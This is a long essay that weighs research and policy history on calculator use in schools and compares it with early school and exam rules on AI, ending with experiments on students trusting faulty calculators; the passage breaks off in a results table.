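Short-term effects aren't a good guide to long-term ones, in either direction. If calculators set pupils back by 0.02 standard deviations a year and the loss accumulated, the average pupil would be 0.16 standard deviations behind after eight years, at about the 44th percentile, and a one-year trial would almost certainly miss the harm. But if we multiplied Hembree and Dessart's +0.137 in the same way, eight years of calculators would put the average pupil ahead of 86 percent of those who had never used one, which nobody believes.

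A proper trial of long-term use would also have been very hard to run once most children had access to a calculator. The comparison group would have needed parents willing to keep calculators away from their children for years, and such parents are probably unusual in other ways that affect how well their children do at school.

The trials also provided little evidence on whether pupils retained their skills after the lessons ended. Researchers usually tested pupils as soon as the teaching was over. Ellington found some delayed tests, but too few for a statistically significant result. This is a serious gap, because the worry about calculators was partly that people would forget how to do arithmetic once they no longer had to.

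Ellington also had too little data to analyse transfer, which is the use of a skill in a new setting, such as a science lesson. A pupil might do well on a page of decimal multiplications and still not notice in a chemistry class that an answer is a hundred times too big. Hembree looked at estimation, the skill a pupil would use to catch such an error, and found results that favoured calculators but were not statistically significant.

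The evidence on the most able pupils is also limited, even though both meta-analyses looked at them separately. Calculators neither helped nor harmed their computation on unaided tests. This is mildly reassuring, but the tests may have been too easy to show much. Hembree found that calculators made no difference to high-ability students' computation scores even on aided tests, and the likeliest explanation is that these students were already getting nearly all the sums right. On such a test, a strong pupil who had missed out on some deeper familiarity with numbers could score the same as one who hadn't. An end-of-unit test in sixth grade wouldn't detect this difference, which might only appear years later in a university mathematics course.

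## When did calculators help and when did they hurt?

Calculators probably hurt pupils when they replaced practice on facts the pupils didn't yet know. They made little difference to pupils who already knew those facts, and they did no obvious harm even to six-year-olds in schools that taught mental arithmetic alongside them. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the average effects, and most of it comes from a few subgroup results, some short experiments and two long school projects.

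### Fourth grade and low attainers

Hembree and Dessart found that calculators had a slightly positive average effect on written arithmetic, but in fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, the effect was −0.152 standard deviations. That would put the average calculator user at the 44th percentile of pupils who learned without one. The fourth-grade figure, which Hodgen and colleagues report, comes from only 7 effect sizes.

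Seven results are reason to suspect that calculators hurt fourth graders, but too few to establish it. The effect was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the true average probably lay between zero and about −0.3. But Hembree and Dessart looked at many grades, which made a chance finding more likely. If calculators had no effect in any of ten grades, there would still be about a 22 percent chance that at least one showed significant harm. Luck is a less convincing explanation given that fourth grade was almost 0.3 standard deviations below the overall average. Still, with only seven results, one or two weak teachers could have shifted the fourth-grade average.

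Later work did not resolve this. Hembree and Dessart added nine studies in 1992, and according to Ellington, these supported or strengthened the original findings. In her own meta-analysis, calculators neither helped nor hindered the written arithmetic of average pupils between kindergarten and eighth grade. But that result combines nine grades, so a problem in one of them could easily go undetected.

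Dean (1980), in *The Effectiveness of Using a Hand-Held Calculator as an Instructional Aid*, studied 137 fourth graders in seven Michigan classes who spent six weeks on the multiplication facts up to 9 × 9. Two classes used calculators for all their computation, three used them only to check their answers, and two didn't use them. The groups did not differ significantly at the end of the unit or six weeks later, and low achievers responded no differently from high achievers. With so few classes, though, Dean could have missed anything short of a large effect.

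The best reason to take the fourth-grade exception seriously is that American teachers generally expected pupils to master the whole multiplication table that year, after meeting the twos and fives in second or third grade. If a calculator can stop children from learning their number facts, it should do the most damage in fourth grade.

The evidence on low attainers is weaker. Hembree and Dessart averaged 13 effect sizes and got −0.107, which was not statistically significant. Calculators may have had no effect on these pupils, or done about twice as much harm as the average suggests. But Ellington later found that low-ability pupils who had learned with calculators got better at written arithmetic.

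Reviewers who didn't use meta-analysis also disagreed. In 1982, Neubauer wanted to keep calculators out of elementary schools and thought they were ineffective for pupils of below-average ability. In 1993, Gilchrist reviewed the research and thought calculators were good for such pupils, who could stop struggling with computation and concentrate on solving problems. Both could be right, because a pupil who can't multiply may get much further with a word problem if she has a calculator, but still miss the practice that would have taught her to multiply.

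### Working out an answer or reading it

Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes an experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz that separated pupils by what they already knew. Third graders spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out each answer themselves while others read it from a calculator, and everyone used a calculator to check. Then they took a test that included problems they had not practised.

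Pupils who knew few multiplication facts did worse on the test if they had read the answers from a calculator than if they had worked them out. The more facts pupils knew at the start, the smaller this gap was, and for those who already knew some, the method made no difference.

The calculator group also practised more problems and made fewer errors. So the weaker pupils in that group probably saw more correct multiplication facts than their classmates, yet they learned less. Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should first learn to calculate answers on their own, and that calculators are then fine "even for basic multiplication facts". The experiment lasted only one lesson, so it can't show whether the weaker pupils would have caught up after a month with the calculators.

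People remember something better if they produce it than if they read it. Psychologists call this the *generation effect*. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* (McNamara and Healy, 1998) describes the original 1978 experiment. Some people read the pair "hot" and "cold", while others saw "hot" and the letter "c" and had to supply the second word. Those who supplied it remembered it better.

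McNamara and Healy argue that producing an answer helps because it exercises the mental steps a person will need again later. Someone might work out 14 × 9 by adding 10 × 9 and 4 × 9 to get 126. They can repeat those steps on the test, whereas someone who copied the answer has not practiced them.

If that is right, producing answers should help only when there are steps left to learn. McNamara and Healy tested this with 64 undergraduates, who practised easy problems such as 40 × 9 and hard ones such as 14 × 9. Half copied out each problem with its answer, and the other half copied the problem and worked out the answer. After ten rounds, the students who had worked out the answers were ahead on the hard problems. On the easy ones, which most students could do before they started, working out the answers made no difference. The third graders showed the same pattern, but the difference was between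 pupils rather than between problems.

Ordinary arithmetic is hard to study in adults because they have already practised it for years. Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008), in *Why Do The Math?*, therefore used arithmetic with letters, in which A + 4 = E because E is four letters after A. Each of 32 undergraduates practised six of these problems 36 times in their heads, and another six 36 times with a laptop that worked as a calculator. The screen showed the correct fact after every answer, so the students saw the same information in both kinds of practice.

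In a test without the calculator, the students reported simply remembering the answers to 70 percent of the problems they had practised in their heads and 48 percent of those they had practised with the calculator. After the 36 rounds with the calculator, they were no more accurate on the practised problems than on new ones. But practising in their heads did not make them quicker or more accurate on new problems, so they had memorised particular facts rather than become better at counting through the alphabet. They may have had no room to improve at counting.

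The students also misjudged what they knew. At the end of practice, they estimated that they had memorised 3.9 of the six calculator problems and 3.3 of the others. Their reports during the test imply about 2.9 and 4.2. Pyke and colleagues suggest that students mistook the familiarity of an answer on the display for being able to recall it. A pupil who makes the same mistake while learning the seven times table will stop practising too early.

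A calculator doesn't always get in the way of memory. The students in that experiment had to use it every time, even when they already knew the answer. Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2019), in *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*, let learners recall the answer if they could and compute it only if they couldn't. Some computed it in their heads, some with a calculator, and some with a calculator whose keys were scrambled. Those with the scrambled calculator remembered the most, apparently because it was so awkward to use that they tried to recall the answer first. So a pupil with a calculator can still learn the facts by trying to recall them before using it, but a good calculator gives the pupil very little reason to try.

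This helps explain why the averages were close to zero. Many pupils in the trials already knew these facts, and the others usually still had arithmetic lessons in which they worked out answers themselves.

### Countries and classrooms that used calculators more

If calculators mostly harm children who are still learning their number facts, they should harm younger pupils more than older ones. International test results seem to show this pattern. Jeremy Hodgen analysed the 2007 results of TIMSS, a study that compares mathematics and science across countries. In Year 5 (fourth grade), pupils in countries with unrestricted calculator use scored significantly lower than pupils in countries that restricted or banned calculators. In Year 9 (ages 13 to 14), pupils in countries with unrestricted use scored higher than those in countries with a ban.

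Countries that differ in their calculator rules also differ in their teachers, their curricula and how much parents pay for tutoring, so this result and the fourth-grade one don't establish that calculators do harm at nine and good at thirteen. In an earlier comparison, from 1991, Switzerland and Korea scored well and kept calculators out of class until late in secondary school, while England and the United States had liberal rules and low scores in number. Foxman and Duffin, in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, point out that France and the former Soviet Union also did well without banning calculators. England's number scores had also been low in 1981, before calculators were common in its schools.

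The results for older pupils are also hard to interpret. When TIMSS tested 13-year-olds in 1995, pupils in Singapore and Hong Kong had excellent scores and used calculators a great deal. But both places introduced calculators in that grade, so these pupils had learned their arithmetic without them. Anyone looking only at current use would wrongly attribute that earlier learning to calculators.

National rules are also a poor guide to what happens in lessons. English primary schools had liberal rules, and their teachers hardly used calculators.

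Comparing pupils within a country avoids some of these problems but creates others. In the United States, NCES found that more proficient students generally had more opportunities to use calculators, and that eighth-grade teachers used calculators least with low-ability classes. This would make calculators look helpful even if they had no effect. In England, too, pupils with higher number scores tended to have more experience of calculators. Foxman and Duffin suggest this may be because richer families were more likely to own one.

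The Leverhulme Numeracy Research Programme, which followed English primary pupils for five years, found lower attainment both among pupils whose teachers rarely allowed calculators and among those whose teachers allowed them on most days. Partly for this reason, Hodgen and colleagues advised against daily use in primary schools. The advice seems sensible, but the pattern could have arisen even if calculators had no effect. A teacher might hand them out every day because the class is struggling, while one who rarely does may be nervous about anything outside the textbook. Careful teachers would then be in the middle, and their pupils would do better for other reasons.

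### Schools that gave calculators to six-year-olds

In 1986 Hilary Shuard began directing the Calculator-Aware Number project in primary schools in several parts of England. Children had calculators to explore from the age of six, and teachers did not teach them the standard written methods, in which pupils set out sums in columns and carry digits. This makes the project a good test of whether calculators harm every child who hasn't yet learned arithmetic.

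Mental arithmetic replaced the written methods. Teachers encouraged the children to invent their own mental methods and refine them over time. They also taught methods that involved "smashing up" numbers. To add 47 and 38, for example, a child might add 40 and 30, then 7 and 8, and then add the two results. Each child also had to decide when to use the calculator.

The children also played with the calculators. Cambridge Mathematics' *How Does the Use of Calculators in Primary Schools Affect Mathematics Learning?* (2017) quotes a project teacher who watched them "experimenting with all the buttons on all the numbers they could think of". According to Janet Duffin, the project's evaluator, many came across decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual. This is easy to believe, since a six-year-old who takes 5 from 3 on a calculator will want to know what the minus sign in the answer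 means.

Kenneth Ruthven's follow-up found that the project pupils later used calculators less than others did, and the way each group had been taught helps explain why. Pupils in the ordinary schools had daily sessions of "quickfire calculation", from which they learned to do mental arithmetic fast or give up. Their teachers concentrated on approved written methods, and the pupils had little experience of deciding for themselves when to use a calculator. When they couldn't see an answer at once, they had good reason to use one. The project pupils had spent years working things out slowly in their heads, so they could try that instead.

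It is less clear how much better the project's pupils were at mathematics. Hodgen and colleagues emphasise their greater fluency and understanding, but Cambridge Mathematics reports no clear overall long-term effect on later results. The school mathematics website NRICH reports that at ages five to seven the project's pupils did as well as others on average, but more of them were at the extremes. Perhaps children who took to exploring numbers did better, while some who needed more direct teaching did worse. An average would not show this, just as it did not show the difference between the weaker and stronger third graders.

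Australian researchers ran a similar but better-designed project from 1990 to 1994. They planned from the start to assess the children's progress and included control groups that did not use calculators. Children with long experience of calculators had a better grasp of number concepts, especially place value, the idea that the 3 in 300 is worth ten times the 3 in 30. Together, the two projects are good evidence that children can learn arithmetic even if they have access to calculators from an early age.

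### Was it the calculators or the teaching?

The gains in these projects probably came more from the teaching than from the calculators. Foxman and Duffin attribute the success of both projects to teachers adopting a more open-ended style and changing the curriculum to match. The schools had also agreed to take part and received support and guidance that other schools did not. Any of these might improve children's arithmetic even without calculators.

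American researchers had run into the same difficulty. By 1982 there were 33 studies in which pupils used calculators together with special teaching materials. None found that calculators did harm, and in about half the calculator users did significantly better. But Ellington warns that the benefit could have come from the calculators, the materials or both. To separate the two effects, a researcher would also need classes that used the special materials without calculators.

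The calculators may still have helped, because they gave the English teachers a reason to drop the standard written methods, which freed a lot of time for mental work, and let young children try out numbers far too large for them to handle on paper. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* suggests an activity that combines calculator use with mental arithmetic. Pupils use a calculator to find different ways of working out 12 × 15, such as 6 × 30, and then use the same method to solve similar problems in their heads and see whether they can beat the calculator.

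Foxman and Duffin conclude that there are two "proven routes" to being good with numbers. Schools can teach mental calculation before they allow calculators, or they can develop both together from an early age, as the English project did. The evidence for the second route is somewhat weaker than "proven" suggests, since the project's results were mixed and Duffin had evaluated it herself. But both routes include a lot of mental arithmetic, and neither was widely used in Britain when Foxman and Duffin wrote. They also found little evidence that anyone in the countries that allowed calculators in class had carefully worked out how to fit them into the curriculum.

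## Why did rules on calculators keep reversing, and are rules on AI doing the same?

Officials kept reversing the rules on calculators because they were usually responding to league tables, elections or the practical problems of running an exam, and only occasionally to research. The main research findings changed little after 1986, but the rules kept changing for more than thirty years. Rules on AI have begun to reverse too, and one of the first reversals took about four months.

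The reversals were smaller than one would think from the headlines. Almost every official body thought children should learn basic arithmetic and also use calculators at some point. They disagreed about the age at which children should start using calculators and whether to allow calculators in exams.

### The American teachers' council and the school chiefs

The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) began cautiously. *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) encouraged calculators but added that they would "not replace the necessity for learning computational skills". The NCTM's *Agenda for Action* (1980) was bolder, calling for mathematics programmes to "take full advantage" of calculators and computers at all grade levels and for schools to supply the machines. It also called for pupils to do more with calculators than check their answers, the one use that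 nearly everyone had approved of in the NCTM's own survey the year before. Its foreword explained that public opinion has a legitimate role in setting goals if the public is well informed, but that surveys "do not in themselves generate recommendations".

In its 1980 recommendation, the council conceded that "a significant portion of instruction in the early grades" had to go to number skills without calculators. Students were to use calculators once doing a long computation by hand was more trouble than it was worth. A teacher could follow this advice and still keep calculators out of most lessons in the early grades.

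In 1986 the council went further and called for all students to have calculators in class and in the related exams. Two years later it asked the chief school officers of the American states to endorse that position. *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988) reports that the request led to the longest debate of their annual meeting. Indiana's chief thought schools should improve drill, and West Virginia's wanted pupils to master basic computation first. Minnesota's replied that mathematics experts and teachers found calculators acceptable.

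The chiefs eventually backed the policy, but added that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills". The council had said almost the same thing in 1979. Hembree and Dessart had published their meta-analysis two years before this dispute, but in Mathis's account nobody on either side mentions a study.

The endorsement had little effect in classrooms. NCES concluded from the 1990 national assessment that schools had not implemented the council's recommendations. The loudest arguments of the 1980s were therefore about a policy that schools mostly weren't following.

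### California's return to arithmetic

California's State Board of Education adopted new mathematics standards in December 1997. The board decided that students should learn multiplication tables and long division, and that schools should discourage calculator use. Cornwell's *Maths goes back to basics* describes a near-revolt by parents before the vote. Opponents of the existing curriculum called it "rain-forest maths", and groups such as San Diego's Mathematically Correct blamed the new teaching methods for falling test scores.

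The decision was also tied to electoral politics. The governor appointed all eleven members of the board (Education Week, 1998). Governor Pete Wilson could not run again, and two seats would open in 1999, so the majority could shift before the state next chose textbooks. Publishers still had to take the decision into account because California was such a large market.

The state gave its reasons in the California Department of Education's *Mathematics Framework for California Public Schools* (2000), which the board had approved in December 1998. The *Framework* quoted the NCTM's 1989 claim that there was "no evidence" that calculators made students dependent on them for simple calculations, and said that more recent evidence was sobering. One of its two pieces of evidence was an email from Leon Henkin, a mathematician who had volunteered in a local high school. He had been excited by graphing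 calculators at first, but after three or four weeks he thought they were about the largest obstacle to understanding in the course. When students had to estimate the slope of a graph they were looking at, they would punch in four numbers instead, and they insisted that they couldn't multiply or divide without the machine.

The other was a correlation from the international TIMSS tests. In Belgium, Korea and Japan, three of the five countries with the highest eighth-grade scores, most students rarely or never used calculators in mathematics lessons. In 10 of the 11 countries that scored below the international average, more than 65 percent of students used them at least several times a week. The writers conceded that this did not prove calculators did harm, but thought it "would be folly to ignore this correlation".

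They addressed Singapore, another of the top five, in a footnote, saying that its students rarely or never used calculators until eighth grade. That is a reasonable argument for keeping calculators out of primary school, but not for barring them from state tests through eleventh grade, as California did.

The writers also said that there was almost no substantial body of reputable research showing whether technology improved learning. Their chapter on technology doesn't mention Hembree and Dessart's review of 79 studies, published twelve years earlier. They wanted careful research before they would recommend calculators in the first seven years of school, but they advised against them on the basis of an email and a correlation. They could have argued that the burden of proof should fall on the new tool, especially with young children, but they didn't. The critics of calculators had no more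 long-term evidence than the supporters did.

Despite their criticisms, they called calculators invaluable for seventh-grade work on compound interest, and suggested that sixth or seventh graders use them to factor 14,478,750. A simple calculator won't factor a number by itself, so the pupil has to decide which divisors to try (2, then 3, then 5 and so on), and the machine does the divisions until the number is broken down into 2 × 3⁴ × 5⁴ × 11 × 13. The exercise makes good use of a weakness that critics had complained about in 1974.

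About a year after the standards passed, the California State University system did the opposite, letting incoming freshmen use calculators on its mathematics placement exam. The Los Angeles Times' *Recalculating the Standards of Math Instruction* reports that the change was meant to make the exam more like college entrance tests. David Klein, a mathematics professor at one of the system's campuses, objected that the exam included problems such as 7/16 × 24 and that more than half of the freshmen failed it. A California student might therefore have taken state tests without a calculator through eleventh grade, then been allowed to use one for fractions on the university placement exam.

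By 2013, state rules varied widely. Robelen (2013) reports in *Calculator Use on Exams to Shift With Common Core* that a few states barred most students from using calculators even in high school exams, while New York and Ohio barred calculators only in elementary school. Two groups of states were writing shared tests for the new Common Core standards. Both planned to bar calculators in grades 3 to 5 and, from grade 6, to allow them in some sections of the test but not others. An adviser to one group called the elementary rule "a pretty easy" decision because young pupils need to build number sense and fluency.

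The NCTM had also changed its position. *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (Cavanagh, 2005) describes a new statement that emphasised "balance" between calculators and work on paper, after years of complaints from parents and academics. In 2011 the council recommended "selective and strategic" use in elementary school, and its president told Robelen that she was "not too troubled" by the elementary test ban. By then, the two sides had more or less arrived at the compromise of 1980.

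### The SAT changes its mind twice

In 1990 the College Board's trustees voted to allow calculators on the SAT, its college entrance test, from spring 1994. *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring ’94 Test* (Pitsch, 1990) reports that questions about calculators had helped to delay the vote. The trustees also approved other changes, including mathematics questions that required students to produce their own answers.

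Some teachers had already found bans hard to enforce. Countryman and Wilson tried keeping calculators out of some classes and parts of some tests, but gave up partly because a few students had calculators on their wristwatches. They also wanted exams to require calculators. They argued that merely allowing them gave an advantage to students whose families could afford better models, and that districts would have to supply calculators if exams required them, just as they supply safe sports equipment.

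In 2016 the College Board partly reversed itself and added a section without calculators to the SAT. It had decided that students' number sense and fluency in calculation were difficult to assess when they could use a calculator throughout. The new section took up 25 of the 80 minutes of mathematics, and the College Board's *Spring 2022 Digital SAT School Day Accommodated Testing Manual* (2022) still includes it.

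When the College Board moved the SAT to laptops and tablets, it dropped the no-calculator part and allowed calculators on the entire mathematics section. Students abroad took the new test from spring 2023 and everyone else from spring 2024. The *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* emphasises a shorter and more secure test that is easier to give, and notes that having fewer separately timed sections helps. A part without calculators would have needed its own section, so convenience was probably a large part of the reason for the change. The earlier worry about number sense applies just as much to a test on a laptop.

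The College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* still bars calculators that can do symbolic algebra, such as factoring x² + 12x + 35 or solving an equation exactly, because they could interfere with measuring the abilities the SAT tests. The board allows the same models in its Advanced Placement exams, where it sees no such problem. The SAT also bars phones, cameras and anything that can connect to the internet. Examiners have to decide how much of the work a machine can do before the test stops measuring the student, and that depends on what they want to measure.

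### England's ban for 11-year-olds

England at first encouraged calculators. In 1982 the Cockcroft committee, which the government had asked to review mathematics teaching, supported using them in primary schools, and the national curriculum later included a section on calculator methods for pupils aged 7 to 11.

The first restriction came from the people who ran the tests. In 1995 pupils could bring calculators to every mathematics paper, but the papers marked questions on which they could not use them. The Independent's *Examiners limit calculator use in school maths tests* reports that Nick Tate, who headed the government's curriculum and assessment authority, said pupils found this confusing and that it was hard to police. The official evaluation, summarised in Spencer's *Calculators rejected for some tests*, found that 11-year-olds were often unsure when they could use a calculator and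 didn't always use it effectively. From 1996 they took one paper with calculators and one without. Standards were also part of the argument, since Tate believed that overuse could be damaging, but the rule would have needed changing anyway because invigilators couldn't enforce it.

Ministers soon asked their advisers how to further limit calculators, which they blamed for poor mental arithmetic, according to Tes' *Pupils plus calculators equal big nothing* (1998). But the advisers' unpublished research from 1996 had found that primary classes hardly used calculators. In the 1997 tests, most 11-year-olds used pencil and paper instead of their calculators, even on the calculator paper.

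Ministers were probably influenced by TIMSS, in which English and Scottish pupils had done worse than pupils in parts of Europe and East Asia. Tes' *Maths study got it wrong* reports that Ann Kitchen of Manchester University reanalysed the results and found no sign that sensible use of calculators was to blame. She thought the drive to ban them in English primary schools rested solely on a misuse of the TIMSS results. California's officials were also relying on TIMSS at about the same time.

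The calculator paper remained in use until Elizabeth Truss, a backbench MP, campaigned against it. In a debate in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 30th November 2011* (2011), she said that she was not against calculators, and described herself as a bit of a geek who had spent her teenage years programming. But she objected to pupils using them too early. She had watched eight-year-olds learn multiplication on calculators before they had properly practised it, and complained that many questions on the calculator paper didn't need one, such as working out how many roses £2 would buy at 40p each. Like John Saxon in 1986, she worried that children would treat the machine as a "magic box".

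Truss and Nick Gibb, the schools minister, relied heavily on international league tables. Britain was 28th in mathematics in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and Gibb said it had been eighth ten years earlier. Gibb also made a better argument, that people who know their times tables will notice when a nurse's dosage is wrong by a factor of five or ten.

Truss became an education minister in September 2012, and that autumn the government announced that it would ban calculators in the tests for 11-year-olds from 2014. The main statistic in Wired-Gov's summary of the announcement, *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012), is from TIMSS 2007, in which 98 percent of ten-year-olds in England were allowed to use calculators in mathematics lessons, compared with an international average of 46 percent.

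This number was correct but didn't show much, because it came from teachers reporting whether they permitted calculators at all. Truss confused permission with use when she told Parliament that only 2 percent of English ten-year-olds did not use calculators. When the survey asked how often pupils used them, only 12 percent of English teachers said that pupils used one in most lessons to solve complex problems, according to Tes' *Calculator ban does not compute, say experts*. The league tables showed no clear link between restricting calculators and maths performance. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* (2012) notes that Hungary and Slovenia restricted calculators more than most countries and came 29th and 20th in PISA, while New Zealand was among the least restrictive and came 13th.

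The critics also had weak arguments. In Tes' *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn* (2014), Jeremy Hodgen, then at King's College London, said that countries that ban calculators "tend to perform worse than others". But his own analysis of TIMSS had found this only among older pupils. It had found the opposite in Year 5, which is much closer to the age of the pupils affected by the ban. Other critics said that few primary teachers used calculators for basic sums anyway. That is probably true, but if so, a ban would have little effect on lessons, good or bad.

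Terezinha Nunes of Oxford made the stronger objection that, without a calculator paper, the tests would assess more calculation and less mathematical reasoning. When pupils have to do every sum by hand, examiners must either keep the numbers simple or accept that some pupils who understand a problem will lose marks through arithmetic errors.

Both sides expected the test to change lessons. Truss said that the calculator ban would "reduce the dependency on them in the classroom", and Sue Pope of the Association of Teachers of Mathematics feared that teachers would "just not use them". American educators said the same about the Common Core tests. Both sides fought hard over a single exam paper because it was the easiest way to change what happened in thousands of classrooms.

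### What happened when NFER took the calculators away

When the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) removed calculators from one of its Year 5 tests, it could see how much pupils had depended on them. *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up* (Stacey, 2014) reports the results. NFER gave the new version to a large, representative sample of nine- and ten-year-olds and compared them with pupils of equivalent ability who had taken the test with calculators two years earlier. The pupils without calculators scored slightly higher on average. They did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions, and with that many comparisons it would not be surprising if at least one of those results were due to chance.

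Stacey concluded that fears of dependence seemed largely unfounded and that the ban might be a backward step. The first conclusion is fair, because if pupils had been unable to do basic sums without a machine, their scores should have fallen sharply. But the government announced its ban between the two tests, so some teachers may have given pupils more practice on paper before the second.

The second conclusion doesn't follow so easily. In the meta-analyses, pupils who had learned with calculators did much better when they could use them in the test, but here calculators gave no advantage. Perhaps the children used them badly, or the questions, like the one about the roses, didn't really need them. If the questions were the reason, Truss was right about them but wrong about dependence, and another solution would have been to set a better calculator paper.

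The ban has lasted longer than most calculator rules. Since the government redesigned the tests in 2016, pupils have taken one arithmetic paper and two reasoning papers. In 2025 they still could not use a calculator in any of them.

### Singapore goes the other way

Truss told Parliament that 98 percent of Singapore's ten-year-olds did not use calculators in school. The figure came from 2007, and by the time she used it Singapore had changed its policy for slightly older pupils. In April 2007, the Singapore Ministry of Education's *Introduction of Calculators in Primary 5* announced that calculators would be introduced in the fifth year of primary school in 2008 and the sixth in 2009. The ministry would also allow them in part of the Primary School Leaving Examination, which pupils take at about 12.

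To do this, it split the mathematics exam in two. Pupils take Paper 1 without a calculator and Paper 2 with one. The ministry said that the questions would be no harder than before. England had used much the same format since 1996, and abandoned it five years after Singapore adopted it.

Singapore, the country that English ministers most admired, had just added calculators to its own tests, which undermines the case for taking them out of England's altogether. But its pupils still spent their first four years of primary school learning arithmetic without calculators, which is roughly the order Truss wanted.

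Singapore also made the change differently. A committee of academics and teachers finished reviewing the syllabus in 2004. The ministry began workshops for teachers in 2006, planned to train every teacher of the two year groups by the end of 2007, and had textbooks rewritten before the exam changed. It wanted pupils to look for patterns without worrying about errors, and to work with real prices from supermarket advertisements. Supporters of calculators had made the same arguments in the 1970s. Research may have influenced the committee, but the ministry's announcement cites none.

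The policy appears to have been stable since then. In March 2021, the Singapore Examinations and Assessment Board (2021) was still publishing a list of approved calculators for the leaving exam, and it barred models that do symbolic algebra. A two-part exam may last longer because pupils still have to practise written arithmetic for Paper 1, which should reassure worried parents, while Paper 2 gives teachers who like calculators a reason to use them.

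### The first rules on AI

In January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, New York City's education department blocked it on school networks and devices, citing harm to learning and doubts about the accuracy of its answers. The block didn't reach pupils' own phones. About four months later, in May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban and admitted that the city had reacted out of fear. Nobody could have found out in that time how ChatGPT affects a child's education, so evidence on learning can't have been the reason for either decision.

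South Korea's reversal was more expensive. In March 2025 its government introduced AI textbooks for some subjects and grades. In August the National Assembly stripped them of their status as official textbooks, which left schools free to use them as extra material. Teachers and parents had complained about errors, workload and screen time, but a party that had opposed the programme from the start had also won an election between March and August. California's teachers had been in a similar situation.

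Most other decisions since then have been first attempts at a rule, so it is too early to say whether they will last. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote AI education in American schools. The following month China's education ministry told schools that primary pupils should not use open-ended AI tools on their own, which is close to the old compromise that pupils should learn basic skills before using calculators. Ohio passed a law that year requiring school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but it left them a good deal of freedom over what to include. This could produce hundreds of different rules, much as calculator rules varied from state to state in 2013.

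Examination bodies have been more consistent than governments. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main British exam boards, treats handing in AI-generated work as one's own as malpractice, and expects teachers to reject coursework that they don't believe is the student's. In November 2025 a government-commissioned review of England's curriculum recommended keeping written exams as the main form of assessment, partly because AI makes coursework hard to trust. The ACCA, a large professional body for accountants, went further and decided to end most remote exams from March 2026, because the technology for cheating was advancing faster than its safeguards. Nearly all these bodies have moved in the same direction because they need to know whose work they are marking, whether or not AI is good for learning.

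### Supervised, oral and two-part exams

In a supervised exam, an invigilator checks each student's identity, removes phones and other devices, and watches the room. If students work on computers, software can block everything except the test and switch particular tools on or off. The Common Core tests used such software to give everyone the same on-screen calculator in some sections and none in others. One of the two groups of states also planned to bar hand-held calculators from its online tests, since students could otherwise use them when the on-screen calculator was switched off.

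Supervision is the simplest way to keep AI out, but it restricts what examiners can test. In two hours, a student can solve equations or write a short essay, but can't work on a historical archive for three weeks, change their mind and rewrite the argument. Schools introduced coursework partly to assess such work, and a return to exams means assessing less of it.

An oral exam can save some of that work. The student writes the essay or does the project at home, perhaps with AI, and then answers questions about it in person. The examiner might ask why they chose one source over another, or change a number in the problem and ask what would happen to the result. A student who understands the work can usually answer, but one who only submitted it will struggle by the second or third question. But a teacher who gives each of 120 students ten minutes needs 20 hours, plus time for marking. Examiners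 also vary, and some students know the material but freeze when they have to talk about it.

When an exam has one part with the machine and one without, like Singapore's two papers, the marks should be kept separate, or students should have to pass both parts. A student who gets 30 percent without the machine and 90 percent with it has the same average as a student who gets 60 percent on each part. The first student can do little without the machine, but a university or an employer that saw only the average wouldn't know this.

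The part of an exam that allows aids is harder to design for AI than for calculators. On Singapore's Paper 2, the calculator does the sums, but the pupil still has to work out which sums to do. If a general chatbot can answer the whole paper, every student with a good chatbot gets full marks and the examiner can't tell what any of them can do. The College Board solved a smaller version of this problem by barring calculators that do algebra. Examiners could also restrict the AI system, for example by allowing one that looks up facts but can't write the argument. Otherwise they have to set tasks that are still difficult with AI, and replace them whenever the systems improve.

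### Why home use is harder to regulate

All three kinds of exam depend on an adult being present, and that is the main reason AI is harder to regulate than calculators were. Even when pupils had calculators at home, teachers could make them do much of the exercise themselves by asking for the working. AI systems also write the working, and can make it look like an average 14-year-old wrote it.

Schools can't see this happening or reliably detect it afterwards. OpenAI withdrew its own tool for detecting AI-written text in July 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. Newer detectors are better, but even a very good one will produce many false accusations if a school checks every essay. If 1,000 pupils each write 20 honest essays a year and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of them, there will be 200 false accusations. Pupils who did cheat can also claim that they were wrongly flagged.

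Schools could stop counting homework towards grades. This would remove most of the reward for cheating, and teachers could use supervised work to find out what pupils know. But it wouldn't ensure that pupils practise. A pupil who lets a chatbot do the exercises from September may not find out that they haven't learned the material until the June exam, when it's too late to catch up.

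## Do students notice when the machine is wrong?

A student who does homework with a chatbot often has nobody nearby to point out its mistakes, and in most experiments students missed many of them. Students also accept wrong answers from calculators. They catch more errors when the errors are absurd or when they already know the subject. Researchers call it *over-reliance* when someone accepts a machine's output even though their own knowledge, or a simple check, would show that it is wrong.

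### Calculators that gave wrong answers

Around 1980, Robert Reys and colleagues gave a 55-item estimation test to more than 1,200 students in grades 7 to 12 and to some adults. They then asked good estimators to check their estimates on a calculator that the researchers had wired to give wrong answers. Even these people usually accepted what the calculator showed. They had learned arithmetic when few primary classes used calculators, so calculator lessons probably don't explain their trust in the machine.

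Glasgow and Reys returned to the question in 1998 in "The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students". The most detailed figures come from *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019), in which undergraduates at two American universities were told they were helping to test a tutoring program, which included an on-screen calculator. In the first study, the calculator added 15 percent to the answers to two of the six problems for half of the 240 students. In the second study, with 120 students, it added 120 percent to those two answers and also got the sign or size of two others wrong.

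| Problem | Correct answer | Answer displayed | Calculator users who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 21% |
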